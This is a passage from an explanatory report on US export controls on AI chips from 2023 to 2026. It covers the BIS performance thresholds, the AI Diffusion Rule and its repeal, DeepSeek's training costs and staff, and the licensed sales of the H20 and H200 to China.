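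The technical limits suited both purposes because fast 16-bit arithmetic and fast links between chips are useful for training military planning systems and general-purpose models alike. Officials could therefore later defend the same kind of limit as a way to stay ahead in general AI. In 2025 Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI, the most capable systems of the time, would itself bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages". Officials had not made that argument in the October 2022 rule, though the rule provided a practical basis for it. The main evidence that some of the rule's drafters already had general AI in mind is McGuire's recollection more than three years later.

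## From the 2023 revision to worldwide limits on chips in 2025

BIS revised its chip controls on 17 October 2023, more than ten months after ChatGPT's public release. Officials now wrote openly about large AI models. Over the next fifteen months, they went from limiting the performance of individual chips to limiting the total computing power a country could buy.

### New reasons for the controls

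In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned AI as one use of fast computers, which could improve data analysis "including through artificial intelligence (AI) applications". In the 2023 revision, it warned of "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern". A foundation model, such as GPT-3, is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. In one heading, the bureau gave the purpose of the new limits as "to ensure ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled".

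BIS still cited nearly the same harms, including nuclear and other advanced weapons, military planning and electronic warfare. But it now said that China would use the chips to train a general AI model, then use the model to design weapons or make faster decisions in battle. This is close to the argument that McGuire later said had guided some officials from the start. The change was mainly in emphasis, since the 2022 rule had also aimed to limit China's ability to "further develop AI".

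BIS also confirmed a link that analysts had only inferred between Sullivan's speech and the October 2022 controls. When a commenter quoted the speech's passage about keeping the largest possible lead, BIS replied that the controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described.

Other parts of the revision suggest that BIS did not want to hold back all Chinese AI. BIS asked the public how to redefine "supercomputer" so that purely commercial data centres would not count. It also asked whether engineers could build AI chips that worked well in small groups but could not join large clusters. One idea was to let up to 256 chips exchange data quickly while slowing their connections to anything outside the group. BIS could then have exempted these chips from the controls, because nobody could have used them to train the largest models.

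### Why BIS dropped the transfer-speed test

Nvidia had followed the A800 with the H800, a version of the H100 whose slower links also kept it below the 2022 limit on data transfer. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) estimated that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. BIS concluded that chips below the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

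BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the end of the transfer-speed test. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, regardless of its transfer speed.

That left another way round the rule. A Chinese company could buy a larger number of weaker chips, each scoring below 4,800, and connect them. CSET explained that BIS probably wanted to lower the limit to 1,600, but that this alone would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. BIS therefore added a second measure:

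performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres

The area includes the processor's built-in caches but not separate stacks of memory. Newer designs and factories fit more computing into each square millimetre, so density is a rough measure of how advanced a chip is. The A100 scores 4,992 with an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04.

If Nvidia had divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would need a licence under the new limits. Mounting several small chips on one circuit board would not avoid the licence requirement either, because BIS adds up the scores of everything on the board.

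These are the limits for data-centre chips sold to China:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS will usually refuse |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS will usually refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | To notify BIS 25 days in advance |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | To notify BIS 25 days in advance |
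| Anything lower | | Nothing under this rule |

BIS could still require a licence after receiving a notice. For chips not designed or marketed for data centres, sellers had to give notice only if the chip's score was 4,800 or more.

### Chips caught and chips left free

Nvidia's specifications give approximately the following results.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Sale to China under the 2023 limits |
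|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Free |
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H100 and H800 | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| L4 | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | Licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,290 | 609 | 8.7 | Notice |
| H20 | 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | Free |

The density limit covered even the L4, a small chip with less than half the A100's processing performance. Patel and colleagues were surprised that BIS had restricted it. The new limits also covered AMD's MI250X and MI300 and Intel's Gaudi 2.

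Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother" making high-performance chips for China. If a company redesigned a chip around the limit so that China could use it for AI, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said, "I'm going to control it the very next day", according to CSIS.

Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not design another useful chip for China, because the density limit would force it back to the level of the V100. They were nearly right about processing performance, since Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only a little higher than the V100. The H20's die was the same size as the H100's but had about 15 percent of its processing performance, which kept the density low.

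However, BIS no longer limited the speed of links between chips, and it had never limited the speed of memory. The H20 could therefore have links of 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100 and well above the old limit of 600. Its memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory matters especially for inference, because a model has to read its parameters repeatedly as it writes an answer. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, described the H20 as optimised for inference and counted more than 1.3 million of the chips, worth over $16 billion, awaiting export to Chinese companies.

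BIS had closed the gap in its chip controls for training but not for inference. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, but this limited only the memory China could buy for its own chips. CSIS noted that Huawei's best AI processors still depended on memory from Samsung.

### More countries, and an exemption for people

The 2023 revision also extended the chip limits to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS would usually refuse sales to those under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. It would usually approve sales to the others, such as Saudi Arabia, but wanted to see where the chips went because Chinese companies had been buying them through foreign subsidiaries. For the same reason, it required a licence to sell the chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer's data centre was.

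Foreign engineers in the United States remained exempt from the new chip controls, but BIS asked companies what would happen if they needed licences for these employees, and how much foreign staff contributed to America's lead in technology. After a university group worried that the limits on Americans helping Chinese chip factories might apply to teaching Chinese students, BIS clarified that the limits did not cover fundamental research.

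### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued its most ambitious rule on computing power. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and set out who was exempt or could expect approval.

BIS explained that its earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of chips from foreign armed forces and intelligence services. It now wanted to control where anyone could assemble enough chips to train the most advanced models. It divided the world into three groups:

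- **The United States and 18 partners.** Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.
- **China, Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.** BIS kept its existing restrictions on them.
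- **Everyone else.** These countries, which included India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, faced limits on the total computing power they could buy.

BIS wrote the limits in TPP. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing a limit by 15,800 converts it to H100s.

| Limit for countries in the last group | Total TPP | H100 equivalents |
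|---|---|---|
| One buyer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A country's licensed purchases, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
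| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Approved companies had their own allowances, which did not count towards the national cap of 50,000, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Two approved companies could together have installed the equivalent of 640,000 H100s in one country by 2027. To win approval, companies had to meet demanding standards for protecting their chips and data. The caps were therefore partly a way to make data-centre owners accept American security rules.

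Large cloud companies from the United States and its partners could apply for a single approval covering most of the world. Approved companies could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. For example, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

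### The limit on model weights

BIS also restricted the export of some AI models' weights, which are parameters adjusted during training. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. BIS required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights are not published, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, about 320 times as many as for GPT-3. Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could still store such weights in most of the world without a licence if they followed set security measures.

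This part of the rule relied directly on scaling laws. BIS cited research on how performance depends on compute, data and the number of parameters. It called training compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", but accepted that better measures might appear. The research supports this proxy best when models have similar designs, because a developer with better algorithms can get the same performance from less compute.

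The national cap would not have stopped a country from training a model of this size. If one owner had all 50,000 H100s and ran them at a third of their top speed, the calculation would be:

50,000 × 989 trillion ÷ 3 ≈ 1.65 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ 1.65 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 6.1 million seconds, or 70 days

A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need more than five and a half years. BIS expected the leading companies to build much larger clusters, and it set the allowances for approved companies about a year behind what it thought the best models would need. The aim was still to delay other countries, as in Sullivan's doctrine, but these now included countries that were not American adversaries.

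BIS did not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. It judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now, and that the best of them were weaker than the best closed models. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a thief would have no reason to steal them. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. Foreign customers could keep using even the most advanced models over the internet, because the rule required a licence only for the weights.

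BIS again exempted people, allowing foreign employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries to work with restricted weights without a deemed-export licence. These companies could therefore still recruit researchers from abroad to work on their best models.

### The case for worldwide limits

BIS's most practical argument was about smuggling and resale. A ban on sales to China is hard to enforce if Chinese companies can buy through subsidiaries in countries without controls. With a worldwide licence requirement, officials would know who was buying large numbers of chips and could set conditions before the chips were shipped. This is a good argument for licences and inspections but a weaker one for national caps, because the number of chips a country has doesn't determine how well it secures them.

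The caps depended more on BIS's view of the models. It believed that the next generation would make it much easier for people without expert training to build biological or chemical weapons and carry out cyberattacks. If someone stole a model's weights once, they could copy them anywhere and nobody could take them back. Keeping the largest clusters and best models in well-protected places would give governments time to study each generation before it spread. BIS based this view on government experts' judgement of models that were only then arriving, so the evidence for it was weaker than the evidence of smuggling.

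BIS also thought the United States had to let its companies build abroad to stay ahead in AI. That explains why it offered them so many exemptions and why the rule became so complicated.

### Objections and repeal

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle opposed the rule, arguing that it would limit their foreign sales without doing much to hold back China, according to TBPN Digest's *US Scraps AI Diffusion Rule, Opening Chip Sales to Allies* (2025). Companies had raised similar worries about the 2022 controls. In comments that BIS answered in its 2023 revision, they warned that broad American rules would lead foreign manufacturers to avoid American technology, and that Chinese suppliers would take over the lost sales. BIS admitted that Chinese suppliers might do so.

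Allies had their own reasons to object. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners. Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, faced the same cap as countries with no defence commitment to the United States. A German company could buy chips freely for a data centre in Germany but not for one across the border in Poland.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with allies. TBPN Digest added that countries denied Nvidia's chips had turned to alternatives such as Huawei's. The caps cannot have caused this, because they had not yet come into force. They could in principle have pushed countries towards Chinese chips, but that depended on whether China could make enough AI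 chips to export while its own companies were short of them.

The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The November rule also restored licence requirements for the countries covered in 2023 and added five more countries. It kept an exemption for companies that help develop and make the chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. BIS therefore still claims authority over advanced AI chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going, but no longer rations them by country.

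## A survey of AI researchers and the DeepSeek models as tests of the shift

The chip controls were based on the assumption that a country short of AI chips would fall behind even if it had plenty of skilled people. A few months before the first controls, CSET asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their work, and most put people or data ahead of computing power. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. It trained them on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 limits.

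### What American researchers said they lacked

CSET ran its survey in June and July 2022 and published the results the next year as *The Main Resource is the Human*. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) also presented them in *Resource Democratization* at AAAI, a leading AI conference. The survey team gathered email addresses for 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences while working at an American institution. Because most were academics, the team added 3,894 industry researchers from LinkedIn. 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it, together fewer than 2 percent of the pool. Two-thirds of those who finished were academics and 29 percent worked in industry.

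Ninety percent of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. When asked what they would spend the money on first if their project's budget doubled, 52 percent said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

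Over the previous two years, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute. But 76 percent had revised a project at least sometimes because they had too little compute, and they had done so about as often as for lack of researchers. Forty-three percent, though, had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

The respondents also judged what had driven progress in AI as a whole and what would drive it next. The table shows the share who strongly agreed with each answer.

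| Source of AI progress | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

These answers favour talent less clearly than the answers about budgets. Even for the next decade, more respondents strongly agreed that compute would matter than that having more researchers would. They expected better algorithms to matter most, and those come from skilled people, though not necessarily from more of them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that CSET itself warned of self-interest in these forecasts, since people who design algorithms may overrate their own future importance.

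CSET concluded that compute was not an "all-purpose lever" for AI progress. Supplying it at home or withholding it abroad could affect some kinds of research a great deal and others very little, so CSET said governments should combine compute policies with measures to develop talent. Lohn and Musser, who co-wrote the report, had recommended a shift towards talent earlier in 2022, so the result suited their argument. But their colleagues Gelles and Kinoshita had expected researchers to put compute first, and said in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024) that many of the findings surprised them.

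### Few respondents built the largest models

The October 2022 controls restricted the chips needed for very large training runs, and hardly anyone in the survey had worked on such a run. CSET measured compute use in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). So few respondents reported using more than 50,000 GPU-hours on their biggest project that Gelles and colleagues had to merge the top two groups. By comparison, training GPT-3 on A100s at a third of their top speed would take about 840,000 GPU-hours.

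The researchers who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it. Gelles and colleagues accepted that progress on large general-purpose models was "presently constrained by compute", but said this affected only a small minority of researchers. That is a good reason for a government supporting the whole field to spend on people, but a poor guide to export controls, because a small minority could build the models that matter most to national security.

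Musser took up this problem in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill. He noted that about three-quarters of the 25 latest models in a widely used database of notable systems were language models, while a much smaller share of AI researchers worked on language. He thought policymakers were paying too much attention to "a few important but anomalous language models". The drafters of the chip controls could reply that those were exactly the models they were targeting.

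Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that researchers without much compute had already chosen subjects that did not need it, which also explains the academics' lack of concern. Because these researchers had adapted to the shortage, a survey of them will understate what they could have done with more compute.

None of the respondents had worked under a ban on buying the best chips, either. An American researcher in 2022 could rent as many chips as the budget allowed, so extra money might well have been better spent on hiring a colleague. Researchers at a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best chips might have answered differently.

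The survey is more useful as evidence of what help researchers in the US want. When CSET asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Many wanted money they could spend as they liked. One asked for "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware", and another described foreign students who did excellent doctoral work and then struggled to continue after graduating. Musser recommended raising immigration caps as the fastest remedy, but admitted that buying chips or denying them to others was politically easier.

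### How DeepSeek trained V3 and R1

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran both. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tests that DeepSeek chose.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its design, called a mixture of experts, splits much of the model into many small networks and sends each token through a few of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

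6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about ten times the training compute of GPT-3. If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, training would have needed 18 times as much compute as it did. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, estimates that V3 needs about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for an ordinary model with 405 billion parameters.

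They saved more by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as 16-bit ones. They also kept the chips calculating while data travelled between machines, and avoided a common method of splitting up a model because it depends heavily on fast links.

R1, released in January 2025, added a second stage of training to V3. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by giving the model problems with answers that a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and the training program scored each one against the others:

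score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more likely. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without human-written solutions to copy. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek repeated the process for R1 with some written examples and further rounds of training.

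The figures below come from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The costs assume that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 chips | Duration | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2,048 | About 57 days | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1-Zero | 512 | 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | Not given | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
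| R1 | 512 | 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The V3 figure is plausible. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so the reported hours imply that the chips ran at about 35 percent of their top speed, close to the usual assumption of a third. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 2.5 million GPU-hours from standard scaling formulas, not far from the 2.8 million reported. DeepSeek had therefore found a more efficient design that still followed the scaling laws.

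### What the $5.6 million left out

The low cost shocked investors. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in one day in January 2025, wiping about $600 billion off the company's value. Many people took $5.6 million as the price of building a leading model, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research or experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying chips. The $294,000 for R1, which DeepSeek disclosed later in 2025, is even more misleading because R1 was built on V3.

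DeepSeek had many more chips than it used for V3. Fortune (2025) reported that Liang's hedge fund began building Nvidia-based systems in 2019 and owned more than 10,000 high-end chips, which proved critical when the United States restricted sales. DeepSeek later confirmed that it had used A100s for work on a smaller model in preparation for R1. Dylan Patel, lead author of *Wafer Wars*, guessed that the company also had access to more than 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20.

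If that guess is right, the final training of V3 used less than 1 percent of the GPU-hours available to DeepSeek in a year. At $2 an hour, using 50,000 chips for a year would cost almost $900 million. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that private speculation put the real cost nearer $500 million. The $5.6 million covers only one successful run, so it is consistent with these larger sums, which describe the company's spending on compute.

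There is also a dispute over how DeepSeek got its chips. In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that the company had large volumes of H100s obtained after the controls began, while Nvidia said DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to a report carried by CTV News. BIS did not ban H800s until October 2023, so V3 shows what a good team could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but is much weaker evidence about the stricter rule that followed.

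### The people who built the models

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. The study, written for the Hoover Institution, a policy centre at Stanford University, found institutional records for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55 percent) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

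In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update covering two more papers and 356 people. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271, or 53.5 percent. Eighty had American ties, and most of them were now in China.

These figures may contain errors because Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that can confuse people with similar names. OpenAlex's records showed Liang spending several periods in the United States, but the Chinese profile translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* describes a career spent entirely in China. The records also linked DeepSeek authors to a children's hospital in Boston and a cancer centre in Texas. If such links are mistakes, the actual share trained wholly in China is probably higher than 55 percent.

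The same problem weakens another of the study's findings, that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had suggested. According to the study, the average author had 61 publications. But Liang described the team behind V2, V3's predecessor, as mostly new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university, and said none had returned from overseas. Not everyone credited on the papers was a researcher, either. The V3 report lists 197 authors, including 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff.

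Still, the main result is hard to dismiss. The AI commission had hoped to weaken China by attracting its best people, but a leading Chinese laboratory was staffed largely by people who had never left China.

### The case that skill overcame the chip limits

Zegart and Johnston concluded that export controls and spending on computing could not by themselves answer the challenge from Chinese talent. They wanted the United States to compete much harder for foreign researchers and to improve its own schools. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further, arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Sebastian Mallaby, who had supported the controls in 2022, told McGuire that his doubts began with DeepSeek. Leaving aside the disputed cost, he was impressed that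 China could make very good AI after more than two years of controls.

This reading holds only if DeepSeek was short of chips. Its success would be strong evidence that skill can replace hardware if it had just 2,048 H800s and some old A100s, but less surprising if it had 50,000 Hopper chips, because it would then be a well-equipped laboratory with good engineers.

Neither Brookings' critics nor its supporters have offered enough evidence that the controls themselves caused the savings. Liang said DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources. But he also said that one of its best-known inventions, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text, began as a young researcher's own idea, and that a team spent months getting it to work. American companies with plenty of chips were also looking for savings, since a cheaper method lets them train a better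 model for the same money.

Talent was the neglected tool only if American policy could have changed where these people worked. Easier green cards might have kept some of the 49 who had spent time in the United States, a group more widely cited than their colleagues. Most of the others had never come, so the United States would have had to recruit them from China.

ChinaTalk's editors noted that a talented person in their twenties can improve an AI model, while work on advanced chip factories usually takes a doctorate and years in industry. Khan had expected a shortage of such know-how to hold back China's makers of lithography machines for a decade. A shortage of AI researchers may pass much sooner. According to an unconfirmed transcript of an investor meeting, translated by The Low Down in 2026, Liang said that such shortages usually end within two or three years because people can be trained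 quickly.

### The case that chips were still the constraint

Liang's own remarks also support the view that computing power matters. When he was asked about raising money in July 2024, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result: twice as much because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. Chinese companies also had more trouble getting chips.

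He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted, but he was speaking to a Chinese publication six months before DeepSeek became famous, so he was probably not addressing Washington. His other remarks do less to support the case for the controls. In the same interview he said that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people. In the 2026 transcript he attributed the gap in the later stages of training mainly to high-quality labelled data, and said that neither money nor chips determined how fast DeepSeek could close it.

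Amodei gave the fullest defence of the policy in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He had helped write OpenAI's studies of compute and now ran Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. He argued that V3 cost roughly what one should expect. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the leading American models of a year earlier by about as much as if their training budgets had been halved. A Chinese model that followed the trend should therefore have cost about one-eighth as much to train as those American models.

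He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, V3 was between five and six times cheaper, which is no better than the trend. But the argument depends heavily on his guess at the trend. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 estimate for better algorithms alone, which he also cited, is only a 1.68-fold improvement a year. At that rate, V3 should have been about 3.4 times cheaper, so DeepSeek would have beaten the trend comfortably.

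He had a separate explanation for R1. Companies had only just begun to spend money on this second stage of training, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected companies with more chips to regain their advantage once spending reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

Amodei also accepted the report of 50,000 chips as a working assumption and put their cost at about $1 billion. He thought that number was within a factor of two or three of what the main American companies had. He used this to show that DeepSeek had used substantial hardware, but it also suggests that the controls had not yet restricted the company very much. He answered that they were not designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. BIS had described a stricter aim that same month, saying its earlier rules were meant to deny even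 small numbers of chips to foreign armed forces and intelligence services.

He argued mainly that a company can hide $1 billion of purchases but not $100 billion, and that the most powerful future systems would need millions of chips. McGuire, reasoning the same way, was not surprised that a Chinese company could make a good model in early 2025, because a state-backed effort could still afford the hardware. He expected each round of controls to hurt China more as the leading models came to need more chips.

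The controls can work only if the best models go on needing much more compute, Chinese chipmakers do not fill the gap, and the United States stops large-scale smuggling and the rental of banned chips abroad. If officials only ever say that the controls have not had time to work, no Chinese success can count as evidence against the controls. Amodei avoided this problem by giving a date. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and said China's access to millions of chips would then decide whether it had such systems too.

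### Skill and chips together

Much of the 2025 argument treated skill and chips as alternatives, but a developer needs both. In a simplified form:

effective compute = number of chips × efficiency

In a hypothetical case, an American company has 100,000 chips and a Chinese company has 25,000. If the Chinese company needs four times as much computing power for the same result, as Liang estimated for his country's best developers, it has one-sixteenth of the American company's effective compute. If its engineers close that efficiency gap, it has a quarter, the same as if it had bought another 75,000 chips at its old efficiency.

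The improvement also makes each additional chip four times as useful to the Chinese company. DeepSeek's skill is therefore a reason to expect less from chip controls, but also a reason for Washington to care more about every chip that gets through. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can copy them and regain the advantage of having more chips.

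## Chip sales to China and the remote-access rule, 2025 to 2026

The second Trump administration kept the chip controls it inherited but also used them to decide which American chips China could buy and on what terms. Between April 2025 and November 2026, it banned one Nvidia chip and then allowed it, made it possible to sell China a much better one, and made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

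### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with equally fast memory or links. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 limits and built it only for the Chinese market, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments.

The ban on H20 sales lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump announced the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. The chip had not changed since April, though officials now stressed it was far from Nvidia's best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the H20 controls as a negotiating chip in trade talks with China.

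Few sales followed. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported selling only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for this, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times that of the H20.

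On 15 January, a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved applications to export certain chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
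| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is less than 1 percent above the MI325X's score, so BIS probably chose the two chips before setting the limits to fit them. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just below the limits, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20.

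An exporter has to meet several other conditions, including these:

- **American supply.** Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- **Remote users.** The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
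- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must check the chips' performance in the United States. It may test a sample from each batch.

The supply condition is hard to check. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on versions of the same 4-nanometre process, so when its factories are full, almost any new H200 takes the place of another advanced chip. An exporter can meet the condition more easily by selling chips already in stock.

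The more lenient review applies only to chips shipped from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent import tariff, before sending them to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the tariff gives the government a firmer legal basis for taking a share of the sales than it had with the H20.

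BIS continued to presume that it would deny licence applications for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. Alibaba, for example, might therefore get a licence to install H200s in Hangzhou but was unlikely to get one for Malaysia.

### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records for AI chip sales to China from December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) said that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, or 26 percent of that total, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

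If all the chips approved for China over six months were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion. That is more than 17 times the 790 million that Poland could have bought over three years under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, apart from the allowances for approved companies.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, together 31 percent of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though BIS approved some of the licences before the Pentagon listed the buyers. McGuire called it astonishing that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)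 reports that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show what was sent.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Mast's committee in July that companies had shipped "very few" H200s and similar chips under the licences. He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

Deliveries then increased, but Beijing delayed many of them. In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

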